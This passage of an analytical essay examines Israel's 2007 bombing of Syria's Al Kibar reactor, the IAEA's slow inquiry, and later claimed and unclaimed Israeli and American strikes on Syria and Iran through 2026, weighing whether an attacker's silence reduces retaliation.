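The silence was also less complete than most of these writers assumed. In 2012 the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly African, Asian and Latin American states, condemned the raid in the final document of its summit in Tehran. It called the attack on "a Syrian facility" a "flagrant violation of the UN Charter" and welcomed Syria's cooperation with the IAEA.

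Heller did not know about the movement's 2012 condemnation when he wrote his post in 2018. He had guessed that the movement stayed quiet because Israel made no legal claim, and noted that the movement had consistently rejected pre-emptive self-defence, most notably in 2005. A reader who had written about the raid in the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law* in 2011, evidently Garwood-Gowers, pointed out the statement in a comment. The blog post that found "general acquiescence" was also written after the summit, and Chachko's article does not mention the condemnation either.

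The statement makes it hard to argue that most of the world had accepted the raid. It also weakens the idea that governments would speak only in response to a legal claim, since Israel had still not made one or even admitted what it had destroyed. Fahmy had predicted that governments would be more willing to comment after the IAEA investigated, and the condemnation came a year after the agency judged that the building was very likely a reactor. But the movement did not mention a reactor, and its praise for Syria's cooperation suggests that it paid little attention to the IAEA's findings.

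Its members may not have thought hard about the passage, which is one paragraph among well over a hundred in a document drawn up for a summit in the capital of Syria's closest ally. The condemnation is therefore weak evidence of what each of the 120 governments believed about the law. Their silence in 2007 is also weak evidence, since they may have given it no more thought.

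## The American disclosure and the blocked inspections, 2008 to 2011

On 24 April 2008 the Bush administration told several congressional committees, the IAEA and the press what it knew about the reactor. It had kept quiet for almost eight months, largely at Olmert's request. In the FAS transcript of the press briefing, a senior official said that Syria would have felt "great pressure to retaliate" if officials had confirmed the story in the autumn. By April the administration thought the risk of retaliation had fallen to an acceptable level.

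### Why Washington spoke in April

Congress had pressed for the facts since the raid. The White House had briefed only 22 members in September and October 2007, mostly party leaders and senior committee members. Two Republicans among them, Peter Hoekstra and Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that October that every member should know what had happened. JTA reported that one of their reasons was that Congress would soon have to vote on funding heavy fuel oil for North Korea under a deal to end its nuclear weapons programme, and they first wanted to know whether North Korea had helped Syria.

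The intelligence committees then wrote a clause into a 2008 budget bill that would have held back funds until officials briefed their members on the strike. A former staff member told Secrecy News that he could not remember the committees ever using their budget power in this way.

According to The Washington Times' *Nuclear disclosure* (2008), Israel, which owned the intelligence, had also blocked its release since the autumn because it feared Syrian retaliation. By April it was more worried about growing tension with Hezbollah.

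The talks with North Korea made the timing of the disclosure look odd. Washington was about to accept a formal declaration of North Korea's nuclear programmes that left out its help to Syria, and evidence of that help seemed bound to strengthen the deal's opponents. In *Why now?* (2008), published on Arms Control Wonk, the British arms control expert James Acton considered three possible reasons for the timing and found none entirely satisfactory. At the briefing, the senior official said the disclosure would strengthen American negotiators by convincing North Korea that there was no point in hiding anything. Congressional aides told The Washington Times that the disclosure seemed designed to "inoculate" the talks against critics.

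The aides' explanation fits what followed rather well. Crail (2008) reports in *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties* that Pyongyang knew about the disclosure in advance and did not respond to it. The two governments had tentatively agreed that North Korea would not deny the American account. Officials who wanted to wreck the deal would have been unlikely to give Pyongyang notice.

Senator Dianne Feinstein, a member of the Senate intelligence committee, feared that the disclosure could disrupt a settlement between Israel and Syria, according to AFP's *Congress Angry Over Syrian Intel Delays As Assad Denies Nuke Plans* (2008). The two countries' indirect talks in Ankara continued despite the disclosure.

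### What the briefing showed and what it left out

The CIA had made a video that combined the photographs from inside the building with satellite images and a computer model. One picture showed the reactor vessel's steel liner, wrapped in thin cooling-water pipes, before workers installed it. Another showed the director of North Korea's reactor fuel plant with the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, in front of a car with Syrian number plates.

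On 10 October 2007 Syria blew up what remained of the building, unintentionally exposing the rooms with the thickest concrete. Their layout matched the computer model that the analysts had based on the photographs.

One reporter asked where Syria would have obtained the uranium fuel, and the officials had nothing they could share. Another asked about reprocessing, and an intelligence official agreed that the project "makes no sense without that". Crail adds that the lack of any known fuel supply made it unclear when the reactor could have started. He also notes that the CIA's public reports to Congress between 2001 and 2006 never named North Korea as a possible nuclear supplier to Syria. The CIA may have left it out to protect its sources, but outsiders had no earlier public warning to check the new claims against.

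Five years earlier, American officials had presented photographs as proof that Iraq had weapons it turned out not to have. Syria immediately used this to cast doubt on the new pictures. The ruling party's newspaper compared them with those that Colin Powell, then secretary of state, had shown the Security Council, and Syria's ambassador in Washington accused the CIA of fabricating the new ones, according to APA's *Syrian envoy says CIA fabricated evidence*. Assad asked a Qatari newspaper whether it made sense to build a nuclear facility in the desert without anti-aircraft defences. That argument is weak, because missile batteries would have drawn attention to an isolated building.

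The Los Angeles Times' *Was Damascus building a nuclear program?* (2008) describes scepticism in both parties in Washington about the timing and substance of the presentation, but Hoekstra called the evidence "compelling", and Feinstein did not doubt it. Hoekstra complained that officials had not briefed the full intelligence committees at the time of the raid, and Feinstein thought the disclosure had come too late. Jeffrey Lewis of Arms Control Wonk accepted that the building was a reactor and questioned only whether it was the same size as the one at Yongbyon.

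A more radical objection came from inside the IAEA. Porter (2017) recounts that Abushady, an IAEA specialist who had been to North Korea 15 times, wrote to his superiors two days after the briefing that the building was too short to hold a reactor like Yongbyon's. The agency later found that much of the building had been underground and that its full dimensions were comparable to Yongbyon's. The IAEA's 2026 findings settled the matter against him.

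### A single visit to the cleared site

The IAEA had studied satellite images of the site in October 2007, without a clear result. The first commercial pictures it could obtain after the raid dated from 24 October, by which time Syria had cleared and levelled the ground. On 2 May 2008, eight days after the American briefing, the agency asked to visit the site and three other places that some member states had linked to it. On 31 May Syria agreed to a visit to the site, but not to the other three places.

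Inspectors visited the site on 23 June 2008. According to the IAEA's first report on the inquiry, GOV/2008/60 of November 2008, Syria let them into every building still on the site and allowed them to take samples, but gave them no documents about the destroyed building. Syrian officials said the building had been a military installation connected with missiles. They argued that it could not have been a reactor because the area had too little electricity and treated water and Syria had too few trained people.

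The inspectors saw enough electrical capacity to run the pumps, and calculated that the pumps could cool a 25-megawatt reactor. Syria said the pumps supplied a civilian water treatment plant about five kilometres to the east. But satellite images showed that the pumps were not connected to the plant before the raid. The images also showed that Syria connected them afterwards and removed part of the pipe that had returned water to the river.

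The agency asked in July for a second visit. Syria first replied that it had to make arrangements with the bodies concerned, then said in August that further steps had to depend on the sample results. When the IAEA sent the results in October and asked for a meeting, Syria replied with a letter disputing them. Inspectors did not return to the site during these years or see the three other places.

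The agency offered to protect military secrets during any further visit, but Syria still refused. Neither the 2008 report nor the 2011 report mentions a demand for a special inspection. Such a demand had led North Korea to announce its withdrawal from the NPT in 1993.

### The uranium particles

The samples contained what the IAEA called a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria had declared no uranium at Dair Alzour, and its only declared reactor was hundreds of kilometres away near Damascus.

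Syria answered in its letter of 11 November 2008 that the number of particles was very small. It pointed out that one sample contained three, while four others taken within 30 metres contained none. It said the uranium must have come from the Israeli missiles, which could have carried it to increase their destructive power.

Armies use depleted uranium in armour-piercing shells because it is very dense. Depleted uranium has less uranium-235 than natural uranium, and the particles from the site were natural uranium, which makes munitions a less likely source. In its May 2011 report, GOV/2011/30, the IAEA judged from the particles' shape and distribution that there was a "low probability" that they came from the munitions or had drifted in through the air.

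The agency had planned to ask Israel what its missiles contained, but according to the 2011 report, Israel supplied no additional information. Israel was the only state that could have directly disproved Syria's claim about the missiles, but a full answer would have required it to discuss an operation it still refused to describe.

The uranium particles showed some link to nuclear work but did not prove that the building was a reactor. The IAEA could not determine where they came from, and by the American account, Syria had not yet loaded any fuel. The particles support the Israeli story that commandos had found uranium in the soil before the raid. If that story is true, Syria's claim that the uranium came from the missiles is wrong. The inspectors also found graphite, which a reactor of this type needs, but the grains were too small to test for purity.

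### What "very likely" meant

In its November 2008 report, the agency still did not rule out a non-nuclear purpose, although it found that the building and its water supply resembled those of a reactor. American diplomats in Vienna drew a firmer conclusion from the report, and titled their cable home *Multiple Smoking Guns in DG Report on Syrian Reactor* (U.S. Mission UNVIE, 2008).

By May 2011 the IAEA, under ElBaradei's successor Yukiya Amano, had moved much closer to the American position. It concluded that the destroyed building was "very likely a nuclear reactor" that Syria should have declared. Dawn reported that this was the agency's clearest official assessment so far.

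Inspectors had not returned to the site, so the change came from further analysis. Two governments had supplied images taken soon after the raid, in which the agency could make out a central hall, a cylindrical shield, rooms for heat exchangers and a pond for spent fuel. The agency also obtained its own radar image, which matched the governments' images as far as its resolution allowed. This partly addresses the concern that the agency depended on images from governments hostile to Syria.

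Syria's purchases of barite, a mineral that makes concrete better at stopping radiation, were also suspicious. Its Atomic Energy Commission bought large quantities between 2002 and 2006 and stopped the remaining deliveries after the raid. Syria said the barite was for radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping papers listed its use as acid filtration. The IAEA also thought it unlikely that the building had been used for missiles, as Syria claimed, partly because of the shape of its openings and because a missile building would not have needed so much river water.

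"Very likely" was still an inference. The agency gave no percentage, and it explained in a footnote that it cannot absolutely prove whether a state has complied, so it must draw "reasonable" conclusions from all the information it has. Amano called the judgement "the best assessment of the Agency", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The agency reported North Korean help only as an allegation, and said it could not assess the three other locations.

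Accounts that date the IAEA's confirmation of the reactor to 2011 are some fifteen years too early. The mistake is understandable, because the Obama White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary on the IAEA Board of Governors Resolution* (2011) said that, "as the IAEA reports", Syria had tried to build a secret reactor with North Korean assistance. The agency had not gone that far on either the reactor or the North Korean assistance.

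The Board of Governors' resolution, GOV/2011/41, also blurs the difference between a probable reactor and an established one. Its preamble repeats that the building was "very likely" a reactor, but its first operative paragraph drops the qualification and finds that Syria's "undeclared construction of a nuclear reactor" breached its safeguards agreement. The Board based a formal finding on a strong probability, much as a court does when it convicts.

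### The vote of June 2011 and the Security Council

The Board adopted the resolution on 9 June 2011. It found Syria in noncompliance, called on the country to give inspectors access and to accept the Additional Protocol, and reported the case to the Security Council. The American envoy called Syria's conduct "one of the most serious safeguards violations possible", according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Sends Syria Nuclear Case to UN*.

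Naharnet's *IAEA Reports Syria to Security Council over Secret Reactor Claims* gives the vote as 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions and Mongolia absent. Russia, China, Azerbaijan, Ecuador, Pakistan and Venezuela voted against, and the abstainers included India, Brazil and South Africa. Arms Control Wonk (2011) pointed out that fewer than half of the Board's 35 members supported the resolution.

Politics outside the case probably affected the result. NATO was bombing Libya under a Security Council mandate, and Assad's forces were killing protesters at home. Russia and China had reason to fear that a referral over a building destroyed four years earlier would be used against his government. The nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2011), doubted whether states would accept the Board's method, because it had found noncompliance with no inspection on the ground since June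 2008. He wrote that many non-aligned countries no longer trusted the IAEA's staff on verification.

The secretary-general passed the resolution to the Council on 16 June. The Council took no action against Syria, and Russia and China did not have to use their vetoes. Hibbs had predicted this and thought Syria might be "off the hook" for the time being.

### Whether the bombing cost the inspectors their proof

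In its 2008 report, the IAEA formally repeated ElBaradei's earlier complaints, saying that the strike and the delay in receiving intelligence had "severely hampered" it. Feinstein supported the raid but agreed with ElBaradei that the intelligence should have gone to the IAEA immediately.

One visit to the intact building in the summer of 2007 would have given the IAEA better proof than three years of work on pumps and uranium particles. Syria could hardly have passed off a graphite core with hundreds of fuel channels as a missile depot.

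Defenders of the strike reply that Syria would never have allowed that visit. Their best evidence is that Syria kept inspectors out of the three other locations, which Israel had not bombed, so the strike cannot explain the refusal. Satellite images showed landscaping and the removal of large containers at these locations shortly after the IAEA asked to visit them. The IAEA acknowledged that this work might have been unrelated to the reactor, but Syria never explained it.

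Syria cooperated more when less was at stake. In 2008 and 2009 inspectors found unexplained uranium particles at its small declared reactor. Syria gave explanations that the samples did not support, then admitted to unreported experiments with a few tens of grams of uranium. In April 2011 it let inspectors visit a plant at Homs to check this, and the agency moved the matter to routine monitoring. Syria was willing to open Homs but not the three other places, so it was presumably choosing what to hide.

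In 2008, inspectors reached Dair Alzour 52 days after they asked to visit, when there was almost nothing left to see. The reactor was perhaps only weeks from startup in 2007, so a similar delay then might have been enough for Syria to get it running, if it had the fuel ready. A strike after that would have risked contaminating the Euphrates.

But obstruction would have done Syria more harm before the raid. In June 2008 it could admit inspectors to bare ground and lose little. If the reactor had still been standing and the IAEA had held the photographs, a refusal would have looked like an admission. The Security Council's inaction in 2011 is weak evidence of what it would have done in 2007, because Russia and China voted for sanctions on Iran in 2006 and 2007. But those sanctions had not stopped Iran, so pressure from the Council might not have stopped Syria in time either.

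Olmert's silence after the strike gave up credit for it and a chance to warn Iran. It also gave Syria time to remove the evidence, whatever Syria would have done before the strike. The reactor's heavy concrete stayed on the site until Syria demolished the ruin on 10 October 2007 and buried it later that month. If Israel or the United States had gone to the IAEA in the first days, the agency could have demanded access while there was something to inspect. Syria would probably have refused, but the ruin would still have been visible to satellites when it did. Going to the IAEA then, however, would have meant naming the target in the weeks when Israel most feared a Syrian missile attack.

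In November 2008 the Washington Institute (2008) warned that the IAEA's handling of Syria might decide whether governments reported the next secret nuclear programme to inspectors or bombed it. After June 2011, a government facing that choice could see that the inspectors had taken three years to conclude that the destroyed building was "very likely" a reactor, and that the Security Council had then done nothing.

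## Claimed and unclaimed strikes since 2007 in Syria and Iran

Israel has attacked Syria many times since 2007, and later Iran. It said nothing about some of these attacks and announced others within hours, and in 2025 the United States openly joined the attacks on Iran. These later attacks allow a rough test of whether silence kept Assad from retaliating, which the Al Kibar raid alone cannot show. If silence prevents retaliation, unclaimed strikes should have led to fewer counter-attacks than claimed strikes of about the same size on the same enemy.

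### The raids on weapons convoys

Israel carried out its first known air strike in Syria after Al Kibar at the end of January 2013. Syria was in a civil war by then, and Israel feared that advanced weapons would reach Hezbollah. About ten jets flew in from the Mediterranean and fired eight missiles from Lebanese airspace at a convoy parked beside a military research centre at Jamraya, north-west of Damascus. The lorries were reportedly carrying Russian-made anti-aircraft missiles. Syria said two people died.

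Israel did not officially confirm the raid, but Ehud Barak, who was still defence minister, came close to doing so in a warning to Hezbollah. On 3 February he told an audience that he could add nothing to what they had read in the newspapers, then called the raid "another proof that when we say something we mean it".

Syria responded more openly than it had in 2007. It announced the attack itself, said that Israel had hit a scientific research centre and claimed a right to hit back, though it did not retaliate. Russia said that such a raid, if confirmed, would blatantly violate the UN Charter, and an Iranian official warned of "grave consequences". Israel's silence could not keep the strike quiet once Syria chose to discuss it. Assad now had nothing like a secret reactor to hide, and a foreign attack suited his claim that the rebels were helping Syria's enemies.

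Two more raids followed in early May 2013, reportedly against Iranian missiles on their way to Hezbollah. Tzachi Hanegbi, an Israeli politician, told Israeli radio that if there had been any raids, they were "only against Hezbollah, not against the Syrian regime". He was publicly giving much the same reassurance that Olmert is said to have sent through Erdogan in 2007. In July American officials told reporters that Israel had hit anti-ship missiles near the port of Latakia and killed several Syrian soldiers. Hezbollah's television channel blamed "stray mortars" from local fighting. The "zone of deniability" worked especially well in this case, because Israel's enemy had supplied an explanation that did not involve Israel.

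Assad did not attack Israel over any of these raids, but that is weak evidence that Israel's silence prevented retaliation. He was fighting for survival and could hardly have fought a second war, so he would probably have held back whatever Israel said.

### Why Israel began to claim its strikes

Israel found it harder to stay silent about its raids as they multiplied. In April 2016 Netanyahu, by then prime minister, said that Israel had carried out dozens of them. In March 2017 Syria fired missiles at Israeli planes returning from a raid, and Israel shot one of the missiles down. The army confirmed the raid, largely because it had to explain the explosion, which was heard as far away as Jerusalem. In September 2018 the army said it had dropped about 800 bombs on some 200 targets in Syria since the start of 2017.

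Israel was now attacking Iran's own forces and bases in Syria as well as Hezbollah's supplies. On 10 February 2018 an Iranian drone entered Israeli airspace, and Israel openly bombed the base that controlled it. Syrian air defences shot down an Israeli F-16. Israel then announced a second, larger wave of strikes, after which both sides stopped.

Events in April and May 2018 count against the theory of silence. On 9 April missiles hit T-4, an air base in central Syria, and killed at least seven Iranians. Israel did not claim the attack, but Russia named it as the attacker within hours. Iranian media published the names of the dead, and an adviser to Iran's supreme leader promised a response. A month later, by the Israeli army's account, Iranian forces in Syria fired about 20 rockets at Israeli positions on the Golan Heights. Israel responded with an openly announced raid on dozens of Iranian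 targets, its largest in Syria for decades, and this time Iran did not visibly retaliate.

So Iran responded with force to an unclaimed strike but not to a larger, claimed one. Casualties probably explain much of the difference between T-4 and Al Kibar. In 2007 Syria could say that Israel had hit empty land and killed nobody, whereas Iran had to hold funerals for those killed at T-4. But the episode also gives Carson's theory some support, because Iran never admitted firing the rockets, and that may have helped keep the exchange short.

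By January 2019 Israel had largely given up its practice of staying silent about its strikes. Gadi Eisenkot, who was about to step down as army chief, told the *New York Times* that Israel had struck thousands of targets without claiming credit. On 13 January Netanyahu told his cabinet that the air force had hit Iranian depots at Damascus airport in the previous 36 hours. A week later the army announced a wave of strikes on Iranian targets while it was still under way.

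Israeli leaders said they wanted Iran to understand that they would not let it establish itself in Syria. A public claim makes such a threat clearer than a leak does, which is why Cheney had wanted one in 2007. Many Israelis suspected that Netanyahu was also thinking of the election due that April. The timing made people suspicious, as it had with Begin in 1981, but Israel had started to speak more openly well before the election was called.

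Syria responded to Israel's new openness about its strikes with anti-aircraft fire and stronger language. Bashar Ja'afari, the ambassador who had insisted in 2007 that Israel had bombed nothing, suggested in the Security Council that Syria might answer attacks on Damascus airport by striking Tel Aviv's airport, though it never did.

Israel's raids on Syria before and after it began claiming them offer the closest thing to a fair comparison in the record. The country and ruler were the same, the raids were of broadly similar size, and the biggest change was in what Israel said about them. Claiming the raids did not lead Assad to attack Israel. The comparison is still flawed because Israel began claiming raids when it judged that doing so was safe. Russian forces had been in Syria since 2015 and Assad depended on them, so he had even less freedom to start a war than in 2013.

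### The admission of 21 March 2018

Between the February clash and the T-4 strike, the Israeli army officially admitted that it had destroyed the reactor. According to a report carried by the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, the army said that four F-16s had "eliminated a nuclear threat not only to Israel, but to the entire region", and it released video of the bombing. Olmert had wanted secrecy because of the danger of Syrian retaliation, which had mostly passed by then.

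Ministers made it plain that they were addressing Iran. Yisrael Katz, the intelligence minister, wrote that the operation sent "a clear message" that Israel would never let countries like Iran have nuclear weapons. Netanyahu said Israel had a consistent policy of stopping its enemies from getting them. The ministers were most likely addressing the United States as well. Donald Trump was threatening to leave the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and had just dismissed his secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, partly because Tillerson defended it. Trump left the agreement in May.

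Israeli journalists had also resented the censorship for years, and both Olmert and Barak published memoirs in 2018. The story was likely to come out in some form, but the government chose the day and the message.

The admission set off a quarrel over credit, since the people involved could now argue in public. Olmert and Barak repeated their dispute over whether Barak had tried to delay the attack. Former Mossad and military intelligence officers disagreed about who had found the reactor and whether they should have found it sooner. Netanyahu praised the government, the army and the Mossad, but in the statement WGBH quotes he did not name Olmert, who was prime minister during the strike.

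The Israeli army said that military intelligence had monitored the Syrian nuclear project for two years before the raid. Amos Yadlin, who headed military intelligence at the time, gave a more modest account in August 2026, putting Israel's knowledge of Syria's nuclear activity in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100", according to Al Majalla.

Syria hardly responded to Israel's admission and went on denying that the building had been a reactor. The warning to Iran had no visible effect either, since three years later Iran was enriching uranium to a higher level than ever before. Iran had known since 2007 who bombed Al Kibar, so it learned very little from the admission. The American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement influenced its later actions far more.

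### The killing of Muhammad Suleiman

Israel stayed silent longer about the killing of Suleiman, the general who had run the reactor project. On 2 September 2026, Ynet's *Israel assassinated top Assad nuclear adviser in daring commando operation* reported the story from a new Hebrew book by Olmert. The book's title plays on "Arizona", the code word the pilots radioed from Al Kibar.

The Times of Israel's *In first, Olmert confirms Israel in 2008 killed top Assad adviser* quotes the main passage of Olmert's account. On 1 August 2008 Israeli soldiers came ashore at Tartus and crept to within 150 metres of the balcony where Suleiman was sitting with his guests. They confirmed who he was and shot him three times in the back of the head. Olmert writes that nobody noticed the soldiers, although quite a few people were on the beach, and that they withdrew to the shore, where a boat picked them up.

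American intelligence documents leaked in 2015 had already attributed the killing to Shayetet 13, Israel's naval commando unit. Olmert's account matters because he was prime minister at the time. But he left office in 2009, and his book is not a statement by the Israeli government, so press reports that call it an official Israeli admission overstate it. In 2024 he had also confirmed, as a former prime minister, that Israel killed Imad Mughniyeh, a Hezbollah commander who died in a bombing in Damascus in February 2008.

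The Times of Israel says Syria suppressed the news for four days and then blamed Israel, while Ynet says Syria made no public accusation. American diplomatic cables that Al Majalla quotes fit Ynet's version better. On 3 August 2008 the American embassy in Damascus called the Israelis the "most obvious suspects", but thought the Syrian government might not be certain and, even if it was, might not want to accuse Israel during the indirect talks in Turkey.

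A second cable, from 14 August, describes the killing as a "source of disagreement" among Syria's leaders. Some wanted to break off the talks if Israel had killed Suleiman, and others wanted to continue. The talks went on until the Gaza war that December. The cable is second-hand reporting by diplomats with limited access, but it is one of the few records of Syrian leaders arguing about how to respond to an unclaimed Israeli attack. An Israeli announcement would have settled whether Israel was responsible, which was part of the dispute, and weakened those who wanted to keep talking.

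Hezbollah blamed Israel for Mughniyeh's death, though neither Israel nor the United States had claimed it. An attacker's silence can make it easier for its enemy to ignore an attack, but Hezbollah had no wish to ignore this one. The planners still seem to have considered the likely response. According to a *New Yorker* account cited by Al Majalla, Suleiman and Qassem Soleimani, a senior Iranian general, were with Mughniyeh that night, and the agents waited until he was alone because the Americans had approved killing only him.

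### Sabotage at Natanz, 2020 and 2021

Natanz, in central Iran, is the country's main enrichment site. Unlike Al Kibar, it was declared, and IAEA inspectors visited it regularly. On 2 July 2020 an explosion and fire wrecked a workshop there for assembling centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. On 11 April 2021 another blast cut the power to the underground halls and damaged many of the centrifuges inside. Iran called both sabotage and blamed Israel for the second. Israel claimed neither, though its public radio quoted unnamed intelligence sources who said the Mossad had carried out the April attack.

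Two days after the blackout, Iran told the IAEA that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent uranium-235, and it started within the week. President Hassan Rouhani presented the decision as an answer to the attack. Iran did not fire missiles at Israel. It had been enriching to 20 per cent since January, and the 2015 agreement had allowed 3.67 per cent. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the start, so uranium at 60 per cent has already undergone nearly all the work needed to reach the roughly 90 per cent that weapons designers prefer.

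Rouhani's word is not conclusive. Talks on reviving the 2015 agreement had opened in Vienna the week before, and a stock of 60 per cent uranium was useful to bargain with. Iran might have taken this step later in any case. Still, the timing is hard to dismiss, and it shows a kind of response that Israel's planners did not need to worry about in 2007. Assad could not answer the bombing by speeding up a programme he denied having, particularly after Israel had destroyed the reactor at its centre. Iran's programme was public and had many parts, so Iran could retaliate by expanding it.

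Unclaimed attacks also made the inspectors' work harder. In November 2020 attackers used a remote-controlled machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work. Nobody claimed the killing, and Iran blamed Israel. Within days its parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 per cent and an end to the extra inspections Iran had accepted under the Additional Protocol. Those inspections stopped in February 2021. In June sabotage at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj damaged the IAEA's cameras, and Iran did not let the agency install new ones until December.

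Silence may have helped keep this campaign from turning into an exchange of missiles, since Iran's leaders could call the blast at Natanz sabotage and promise revenge at a time of their choosing. But it did not slow enrichment or protect inspections.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance over uranium traces at undeclared sites. The next day Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites, missile bases and commanders, and Netanyahu announced the campaign within hours. On 22 June American bombers attacked the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and a nuclear complex at Esfahan, and Trump announced the attack on television.

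Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones at Israel, killing about 30 people. Its response to the United States was much milder. On 23 June, after giving warning, it launched 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, and nobody was hurt. Iranian officials pointed out that the Americans had dropped 14 of their largest bombs. A ceasefire took effect the next day.

Trump had loudly claimed the American raid, which, in the loose sense of "audience cost", should have put great pressure on Iran's leaders to hit back hard. They found a way to be seen to respond without risking much more. The simple model of Assad's choice omits this option because it includes only doing nothing and retaliating. A government that can make a token response has less need of the attacker's silence. Syria had no obvious token response in 2007, because firing a few missiles at a base in neighboring Israel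 would have been far more dangerous than firing a salvo, with advance warning, at a base in the Gulf.

Iran's two responses also show that who attacked, and for how long, can matter as much as what the attacker said. Israel and Trump announced their attacks equally openly, but Israel had spent ten days killing Iranian generals and scientists, while the American bombing lasted one night.

### How the IAEA lost track of the uranium

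The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent before the attacks. The agency counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium, so the calculation is

440.9 kg × 0.6 ÷ 25 kg ≈ 10.6

or enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. That alone would be nearly enough for five weapons on the same measure.

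Inspectors counted this uranium until June 2025. According to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran suspended cooperation later that month under a new law, saying this was partly because the IAEA had not condemned the attacks. In September the two sides agreed in Cairo on how inspections would resume, but Iran took no steps to carry out the deal. In November the IAEA Board passed another resolution, by 19 votes to 3 with 12 abstentions, and Iran formally cancelled the deal.

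The bombing also prevented inspectors from visiting a new enrichment plant at Esfahan. Iran had declared the plant shortly before the war, and the visit was due on 13 June, the day the bombing began. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, writes that five months later the agency still did not know the plant's precise location, whether the strikes had hit it or whether it held nuclear material. She also thinks that Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium and some centrifuges probably survived.

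In September 2026 the IAEA reported on Syria and Iran on the same day. *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026) quotes the agency's warning that its lack of information about the Iranian uranium needed attention "with the utmost urgency". By then the agency had resolved its questions about Syria, helped by a new government in Damascus and by finally gaining access to a hidden store of uranium.

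Eight days later the Board reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. The majority was stronger than the one that had reported Syria in 2011, but the referral was unlikely to have more effect because Russia and China could veto any measure. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the step "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

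Iran argues that the attacks caused the noncompliance it is accused of. This is wrong about the finding of 12 June 2025, which came before the bombing and concerned older matters. The argument is stronger on access, because Iran had let inspectors count its uranium and its enemies then bombed the places where they counted it. Iran's ambassador in Vienna said that it would cooperate "only to the extent that circumstances and safety permit". The four Western powers reply that, by the IAEA's own account, no technical obstacle now keeps the inspectors out (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

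### The war of 2026

The ceasefire of June 2025 lasted eight months. On 28 February 2026, during talks on the nuclear programme, the United States and Israel launched hundreds of air strikes across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump announced the attack in a recorded statement the same day and said its purpose was regime change.

Iran responded within hours, firing missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases and allies around the Gulf. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and Hezbollah joined the fighting. A token response was unlikely this time because the attackers had killed the leader who might have ordered one and had said they wanted his government gone.

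A ceasefire began in April, and in June the two governments signed a memorandum meant to end the war. Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) shows how little they agreed on what it meant. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said it gave inspectors access shortly after an Iranian deputy foreign minister had said there were no plans for any. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July after attacks on ships in the strait.

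By December the fighting had given way to a blockade. CBS News' *Live Updates* reported on 4 December that the American navy had redirected 163 ships and that Iran refused to reopen the strait until its seven conditions were met. Trump said that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had a new government, which Eisenkot, the former army chief, was close to forming.

Gulf News' *Middle East conflict* (2026) reports that Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, said that if the Americans resumed their attacks, Iran could strike the AI data centres that US companies were building in the region.

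Private diplomacy continued during the war, whose aims and losses were public, but had not ended it. Yeni Safak's *Iran and US exchange messages via Qatar and Pakistan, envoy says* describes Qatar and Pakistan acting as go-betweens, much as Turkey is said to have done in 2007.

IAEA inspectors made almost no progress in these months. Other Iranian nuclear facilities had come under attack in the new war, and the agency had been able to visit only Bushehr, an undamaged power plant, that autumn. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material.

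### Comparing the cases

| Attack | Claimed? | Size | Response | Effect on inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Kibar, 2007 | Not fully until 2018 | One building | No force | One visit, to a cleared site |
| Suleiman, 2008 | No, but Olmert confirmed it in 2026 | One man | No force | None known |
| Convoys in Syria, from 2013 | Mostly not | One convoy or depot at a time | Threats | None, as the targets were not nuclear |
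| T-4 air base, April 2018 | No | One base, at least seven Iranians dead | About 20 rockets a month later | None |
| Iranian targets in Syria, May 2018 and January 2019 | Yes, at once | Up to dozens of targets | Anti-aircraft fire and threats | None |
| Natanz, 2020 and 2021 | No | A workshop and a power supply | Enrichment to 60 per cent | Natanz stayed open to inspectors, but Iran was cutting access elsewhere |
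| Iran, June 2025 | Yes, at once | Twelve days of bombing | Hundreds of missiles at Israel, 14 at an American base | No access to the bombed sites since |
| Iran, from February 2026 | Yes, at once | Hundreds of strikes on the first day, supreme leader killed | Missiles across the region, Hormuz closed | Only Bushehr open |

The table cannot separate the effect of claiming an attack from the effect of its size, a problem statisticians call confounding. The two attacks that led to full-scale war were both claimed at once, and most of the unclaimed ones drew no military response, as we would expect if silence reduced retaliation. But those two attacks were also by far the largest, and large attacks provoke more retaliation whatever the attacker says. They are also nearly always claimed, because nobody can bomb a country for twelve days without admitting it.

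Some invented numbers show how misleading this can be. Suppose that a state carries out 100 small strikes and 10 large ones. It stays silent about 90 of the small ones and claims the rest. Suppose also that the victims retaliate after 5 per cent of small strikes and 90 per cent of large ones, and that claiming makes no difference at all. Retaliation then follows 5 per cent of the unclaimed strikes. For the 20 claimed strikes the rate is

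(10 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.90) ÷ 20 = 47.5 per cent

Claimed strikes would look more than nine times as dangerous, although the claim did nothing.

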